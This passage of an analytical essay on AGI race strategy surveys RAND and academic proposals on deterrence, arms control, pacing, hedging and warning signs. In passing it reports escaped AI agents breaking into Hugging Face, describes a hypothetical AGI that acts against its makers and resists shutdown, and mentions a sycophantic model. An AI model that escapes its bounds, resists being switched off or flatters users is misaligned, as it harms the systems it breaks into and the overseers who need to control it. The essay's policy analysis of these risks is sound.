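Some of these measures conflict. A government can't make its data centers vulnerable to reassure a rival and also make them safe from attack, and the more it reveals about its AI, the more it helps an attacker choose targets. Mueller prefers measures with few such conflicts, like spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he thinks companies that need investors will oversell it whatever the government says. By his reasoning, the White House's language about a race for global dominance is a mistake even if nobody acts on it.

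Mazarr combines several of these ideas in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest in intelligence on foreign AI, keep up in developing and using AI, and prepare society for AI-related disasters. He cares most about this preparation, which includes protecting power grids and other infrastructure and planning how to keep operating when systems fail.

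He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, and to arrive sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no country would gain total control in a single moment, and the more likely danger would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. His strategy fits that future well, but in a very fast takeoff a promise not to attack would be much less reliable, because the country that fell behind would have the strongest reason to break it.

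In April, RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes a related approach. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

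Frelinger and Mueller's approach could make coming second less terrible. In the earlier example, if a country's expected loss from being eclipsed fell from 100 to 50, a 30% chance of being eclipsed would amount to a loss of only 15, and an attack that meant a loss of 20 would no longer make sense. The approach could therefore make the United States less likely to start a war as well as harder to attack. But Beijing might see new American defenses against Chinese weapons as part of the race.

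### A cartel of AI powers

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can limit AI. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and it is present throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors could visit a nuclear plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but to check what an AI model is for, they might need to see code, training data and plans that would reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets.

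Vaynman and Volpe instead want to make military AI easier to recognize. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would, for example, require weapons with AI to use separate hardware or carry a digital mark. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members.

Their precedent is the rocket. In the early 1960s, the rockets that launched satellites and the missiles that carried warheads were deployed in similar ways. Later the superpowers put missiles in hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. These choices had other purposes, but they made the two uses easy to tell apart.

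Companies might join an agreement on AI for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe say that American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies similarly want government contracts and would rather help write the rules than have others write them.

The cartel might reduce suspicion about drones and missiles, but it would do less to reduce the fear that could motivate a preventive attack. A general model could alarm a rival even if the lab training it has no military purpose, and a digital mark on a weapon doesn't show how close that lab is to superintelligence.

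Vaynman and Volpe also admit that their proposal works only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage. They assume that the leading powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that the first to reach AGI won't gain a massive advantage over its rivals. The cartel can therefore work only if the second and third premises of the race argument are false, because otherwise no member could trust the others.

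Brundage is more optimistic about inspections. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, only a few companies make the best ones, and large data centers are hard to hide. Governments could try to account for nearly all of this computing power, leaving little for a secret project. Special hardware might confirm some facts about a model without revealing the rest. He thinks researchers could develop such methods if governments paid for them soon, but past arms control agreements took years to prepare.

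He would back these rules with penalties ranging from lost access to chips up to military action by a group of states. This resembles MAIM, except that states would agree on the rules first. A country that broke a rule would have some warning of what to expect, and other governments would be less likely to mistake the response for unprovoked aggression.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises under deep uncertainty. AI progress may be harder to judge than nuclear forces, because much of it is in private code and data. She assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so this period could be long. A faster race could shorten it if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and information about computing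 power.

Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see, for example, how a blockade might look to the other side. If American and Chinese systems made similar forecasts, leaders might be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument depends on how much a faster race would raise the yearly chance of war, and her disagreement with Brundage is largely about this. As a rough calculation, if the chance of war is 2% a year and AGI is 20 years away, the total chance of war before AGI is about 33%. Cutting the period to ten years would lower the total to about 18%. But if the faster race raised the yearly chance to 5%, the total over ten years would be about 40%, and the slower race would be safer.

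Brundage thinks racing adds a lot of risk. He says AI companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He accepts that part of the change may come from better testing methods. But companies were still releasing models with problems they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written policies that let them weaken their safeguards if competitors did.

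He expects the same pressure on armed forces. One example is a "flash war", named after the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading sent stock prices plunging within minutes. Two military AI systems could react to each other so quickly that a skirmish becomes a war before any leader understands what is happening, and a hotline might be too slow to help.

Some of his dates were too early. He predicted that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and math by the end of 2025, which METR's time horizons for that period don't support. But his warning about carelessness has seemed more credible since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

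The nuclear history Kreps cites also only partly supports her argument. The crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the atomic bomb existed, so the new weapon didn't end the uncertainty. Shared forecasts may not help much either. Mueller thinks decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors affect them and there are few past wars to learn from.

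Kreps is more convincing about secrecy, and most of the benefit she describes seems to come from openness, which doesn't require a race. She admits that openness poses a dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that doesn't. Competition makes that dilemma worse. A secret Manhattan Project would raise both Kreps's concern about secrecy and Brundage's concern about speed.

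### Pacing and talks in late 2026

ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reports that Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower race had three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

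Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. So a company can slow down during a race, at least after a serious scare. It is less clear whether it can stay slow while others continue. In February, Anthropic had acted as Brundage predicted. It dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

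Pacing could also make a preventive attack less likely, but only if China can see that American labs have slowed down. Evaluators chosen by American companies may reassure Americans without convincing China. Keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, as Amodei wants, would leave China with much of its reason to be afraid.

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced on September 25 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

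The result so far is modest, since the September announcements only describe plans and it isn't yet clear whether the channel works in practice. The channel builds on a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Brundage notes that the superpowers set up their nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so having a channel before an AI crisis would be an improvement.

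A direct channel between Washington and Beijing would be most clearly useful after an accident. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the United States had ordered the attack. A quick call from Washington could help if they believed it. The channel would do less to calm a government that feared permanent defeat, because it would want to know how close its rival was to superintelligence. The two countries would have to exchange information about computing power and automated research to answer that, and both have so far treated much of this as secret.

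## What should a government do while the experts disagree?

Officials have to write budgets before anyone knows how soon AGI will come or what a lead in it would bring. They can still choose sensibly if they compare the downsides of each policy in each possible future, and how quickly they could change course.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Joseph Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Webster studies energy and the Indo-Pacific at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He is a different person from Graham Webster, who interviewed former Biden officials about chip controls.

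Sprinters expect human-level AI soon and think the first country to have it will probably stay ahead for good. They would build huge data centers for training, add electricity from any source, hoard advanced chips and try to stunt China's progress. They would also guard sites like Spruce Pine, which supplies the ultra-pure quartz that chipmakers need. Webster thinks a real sprint would take priority over every other long-term security investment and might mean canceling a new fighter jet or attack submarine. If AGI didn't arrive, the country would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and China could have cemented its industrial lead.

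Marathoners, who include Kyle Chan and most of the China specialists Webster names, expect AI to change one industry after another but do not expect AGI by 2030. They care more about inference (running finished models for users) than about training. They would therefore build smaller data centers near users, add solar power, batteries and grid capacity, and recruit engineers from abroad, especially India. If the sprinters are right, this approach risks a late start.

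Skeptics, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, think AGI is decades away if it comes at all. They would fund AI only where its benefits are indisputable, and would buy more ships and long-range missiles. Webster considers this the riskiest course, because skeptics have little protection if they are wrong, except watching AI closely. AI can also change quickly. For example, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in under two years. A government that noticed such a change too late might have to spend more on catching up than it would have spent on a sprint.

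Webster recommends the marathon for now, with readiness to sprint, because that policy is the easiest to scale up or down. In August 2025 he also argued that AI was already powerful and that AGI looked unlikely in the near term. The point about AI's power still holds, but the models of 2026 make near-term AGI look more likely than it did then.

His camps also combine the question of when AGI will arrive with the question of whether it will be decisive, and the two are better treated separately. Miles Brundage expects AI to do most computer work by 2027 and fears the race itself, so he doesn't fit any of the three camps.

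### Three strategies in three worlds

The table gives the main loss from each strategy in each of three possible worlds. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the choice works. Zero means no regret, and 100 means China gains lasting dominance.

| Strategy | AGI is soon and decisive | Progress is gradual | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | Risk of sabotage, war or loss of control (20) | Neglect of factories, ships and adoption (30) | The same neglect, plus idle data centers (40) |
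| Marathon | Late start on AGI (60) | Some ground lost at the frontier (5) | Money wasted on disappointing AI tools (10) |
| Skeptics' course | Chinese dominance (100) | Late use of a valuable technology (30) | Almost none (0) |

If gradual progress is four times as likely as a stall, sprinting is better than the marathon only if the first world is more than about 39% likely. The skeptics' course is best only if a stall is more than about 70% likely.

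The 39% threshold depends mostly on the marathoner's loss of 60, which reflects how fast the government can change course. If officials could start sprinting within weeks and cut that loss to 30, the sprint would be worthwhile only if the first world had at least a 72% chance. If they took years and the loss was 90, a 27% chance would be enough. The threshold also rises if sprinting is more dangerous than the table assumes. Raising the sprint's loss in the first world from 20 to 50 would move the threshold to 72%.

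The first world requires AGI to come soon and be decisive. An official who sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 40% chance that it would then be decisive, should put the chance of that world at 24%. Benchmark gains are a reason to raise the 60%, but they are much weaker evidence about the 40%. The table also has no column for AGI that comes soon but gives no one dominance, which that official would consider more likely, at 36%. In that world, a country would need wide adoption and good safety work more than a sprint.

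The United States may lose less from a late start than Webster suggests, because American companies are sprinting anyway, with far more money than the federal government spends on AI research. A government that chose the marathon would probably still have the world's best models inside its borders. The more likely problem is that it would lack the security and expertise to deal with them.

Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that leaders should first rule out strategies with catastrophic and irreversible risks, including risks to foreigners, and only then weigh their own country's interests. This rule would exclude a sprint to AGI that carried a serious chance of losing control of AI, however large the potential benefits. It is harder to apply if a rival is building the same dangerous system, because holding back then carries a catastrophic risk too.

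### RAND's five hard problems

Jim Mitre of RAND and his colleague Joel Predd set out a broader test in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate subcommittee the next month. They think AGI could create five problems for national security:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that also disables the victim's means of retaliating in kind.
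2. Systemic shifts. AGI might gradually change what wins wars, for example by favoring forces that find targets over forces that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. The states that adopt it best would gain most.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people through making a pathogen or malware that they couldn't have made alone.
4. Artificial entities. AGI might act on its own in the world, against its makers' wishes, and resist people who try to turn it off.
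5. Instability. Countries racing to AGI might start a war because they misjudge how close a rival is.

A policy that eases one problem can make another worse. In RAND's 2025 interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security*, Mitre said a sensible strategy should "not over-optimize for any one" of the five problems. A Manhattan Project makes sense if the only worry is that China will get a wonder weapon first, but it could push China into racing and so add to instability. A moratorium would reduce the danger of AI escaping control but could let another country get ahead.

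The list of five problems is a useful check on the race argument, which is mostly about the first problem. It is less useful for choosing a policy, because it doesn't weight the problems. Almost every policy helps with some and makes others worse, so officials still have to judge which are most likely and most dangerous.

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Officials can work on an answer without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say they plan for AGI despite the uncertainty because a government that assumed it was impossible would be "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, also advises governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including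 AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### Can the runner-up win?

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) develops Kahl and Mitre's five races into a case for resilience. He argues that reaching AGI would only start a stream of benefits and of harms from accidents, misuse and unrest, and that the country that gains most would be the one whose total benefits most exceed its total harms.

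He expects the accidents based on older work by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. AI agents act fast, behave unpredictably and connect to systems that already have this weakness. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

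In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower eventually overtakes the winner. His graphs have no figures, so the numbers here are hypothetical. If AI brings the winner 100 a year in benefits and 90 in costs, the winner gains 10 a year and is 40 ahead when the runner-up starts four years later. The runner-up has the same benefits but costs of 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. It closes the gap by 4.5 a year and overtakes the winner about nine years after starting.

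The result depends heavily on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If the winner's costs were 50, the same 5% saving would take 80 years to make up for a four-year head start. If the winner used its AI to keep improving its AI, the runner-up might never catch up. Jackson deliberately sets aside futures in which the first country gains a massive and lasting advantage, so he explains how a country can do well in a long race without showing that the race will be long.

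His practical advice can be useful even if his forecast is wrong. A company can cap how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour. A power company can keep the ability to run its grid by hand. Data center operators can develop ways to cut off one misbehaving customer without cutting off the rest, and local emergency managers can find out whether they have the legal power to order a cutoff. Officials may not know at first whether a foreign government, a criminal or the AI itself caused the trouble, but most of these measures work in all three cases.

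### How much common ground is there?

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, five RAND researchers (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried to find goals that both sides of the debate could accept. They include Edward Geist, who doubts that AI could find every nuclear weapon, and Matt Chessen, who wants an Apollo-style program. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that keeps people in meaningful control of their future, and enough stability among rival powers to make that possible. Each depends on the other, so a country that cares only about safety at home or only about its rivals would fail at both.

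The study has drawn at least some academic interest in China. Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, introduces a Chinese version of the study at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yuan was most struck by its claim that the two rivals share one interest, because neither wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

A sprinter can accept that goal and still conclude that winning the race is the best way to protect American self-determination. The shared interest becomes a reason for restraint only if both governments think the race could leave them both worse off.

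This fall RAND published a more detailed strategy called Freedom of Action, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Its main idea is that nobody knows how AI will develop, so the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. It would invest in AI safety, ways to track frontier AI at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, modernized security agencies and plans for a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also aims to preserve leaders' long-term options. Keeping options open isn't a cheap alternative to a race, because the means to verify a treaty or secure a data center exist only if somebody has paid to develop them.

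### Measures that make sense in most worlds

Some measures would be worth having whether AGI comes in 2028, in 2048 or never:

- Protecting model weights. A secure lab keeps its lead if AGI is close, and its trade secrets if it isn't. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a tame problem, patching known flaws in a lab's computers, from a wicked one, stopping disloyal insiders without making research unbearably slow. The camps can agree on patching right away. They disagree about how much speed to give up to keep out Chinese spies.
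- Testing capacity. A government that can test models itself doesn't have to rely on a company's claims about how powerful or how safe they are. In a video RAND published with his testimony, Mitre said agencies need enough computing power and suitable networks to experiment, and should put the technology in the hands of the people who would use it.
- Government expertise. Mitre thinks technologists are a little out of their depth on national security, while many security officials don't know where AI is going. Officials who understand both would also be better at resisting hype.
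- Power supply. Webster recommends building all kinds of generation in any scenario. Transmission lines and ordinary power plants would still serve factories and homes if AI disappointed. A plant that can only supply one remote data center is much more of a gamble.
- Resilient nuclear command. *Against racing to AGI* warns that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems. Backup communications and well-tested manual procedures would help against this danger and also against ordinary hackers. They are less alarming to a rival than a missile shield, because they don't help anyone strike first.

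Webster adds two more, keeping skilled foreign workers and being careful with tariffs on AI equipment from friendly countries.

Officials who take these measures still have to make the most contentious decisions: whether to cancel weapons programs to pay for AI, how strictly to limit China's access to chips, whether to merge the labs, how much AI research to keep secret, and whether to slow frontier AI development.

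Even people who expect AGI soon disagree about the last choice. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up. It also proposes that countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Aschenbrenner shares much of the group's view of how powerful AI will become, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about whether to keep research secret and protect a lead. A compromise, such as racing to superintelligence while publishing the research, could easily be worse than either approach.

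### What if the signs come too late?

The best objection to Webster's advice is that a fast takeoff would leave no time to switch. Suppose AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in a year. If Congress needs six months to approve a program and builders then need two years to finish a secure data center, a government that waits for clear evidence will finish about eighteen months late. "Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI", an essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, makes a similar point. The nuclear powers had years to learn to live with their weapons, and the essay suggests that countries may now have to build the equivalent safeguards in advance.

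This objection defeats a policy of watching and waiting, but not every kind of hedging. A government can do the slow work first by choosing a site, connecting the power, getting staff security clearances and passing a law specifying which emergency powers apply under which conditions. Webster suggests something like this when he says marathoners could lay the groundwork for a vast AGI data center campus. If preparation cut the remaining work from thirty months to three, the government would be ready with nine months of the takeoff left.

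Preparation also includes deciding what to do. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that leaders rarely choose their crises. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's foreign commitments before the September 11 attacks, and Biden wanted a stable relationship with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. RAND has been rehearsing such crises in games. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, face an AI crisis that is also a step toward a transformed world. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 more games about severe economic disruption from AI. Games are weak evidence of what would happen, but they are an inexpensive way to identify decisions that nobody has the authority to make.

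The government can already stop AI quickly. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Rasser wants measures between inaction and shutdown. These would also make early action more likely, because an official who can only do nothing or turn everything off will wait for very strong evidence.

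Hedging still can't fully protect a country from a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, because the country could rely only on what it had already built. Someone who thinks such a takeoff is likely should want many of these preparations at full scale now. But a crash program that Congress had just begun wouldn't be ready either.

### Which signs should trigger a change?

Webster tells officials to adjust to the latest developments, but admits that people may recognize AI progress late. He doesn't say which development should start a sprint. Other works in this debate contain signs that officials could use to decide, though most were proposed for other purposes.

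| Sign | What it would suggest | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A lab can supply a million top-level programmers (Mitre) | The cyber balance is about to change | The lab may exaggerate, and the sign may come late |
| AI does AI research without people (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A fast takeoff may have begun | Partial automation has no clear end point |
| Each new model raises research productivity by over 15% per point on Epoch's index (Cunningham and colleagues) | Progress can sustain itself | Only the labs can measure it |
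| The gap between leader and followers widens | Small leads are growing | Labs may hide their best models |
| China builds a vast AGI data center campus (Webster) | Beijing may have started to sprint | The same chips can run ordinary services |

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model that reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity is supposed to get stronger safeguards. Triggers like this cover only OpenAI's own models. The United States has no public equivalent for national strategy.

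A government shouldn't require the same strength of evidence for every action. On the invented numbers in the strategy table, a full sprint becomes worthwhile at a 39% chance that AGI is soon and decisive. A preparation that costs 5 and would reduce the loss in that world by 30 becomes worthwhile at about 17%. Officials could therefore send testers into the labs or approve a secure site after one worrying sign, but wait for much stronger evidence before nationalizing the labs or making cuts to the rest of the military.

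The first three signs depend on information inside the labs. If companies don't have to report how much of their research is done by AI, the government could miss the trigger even if it has chosen the right one.
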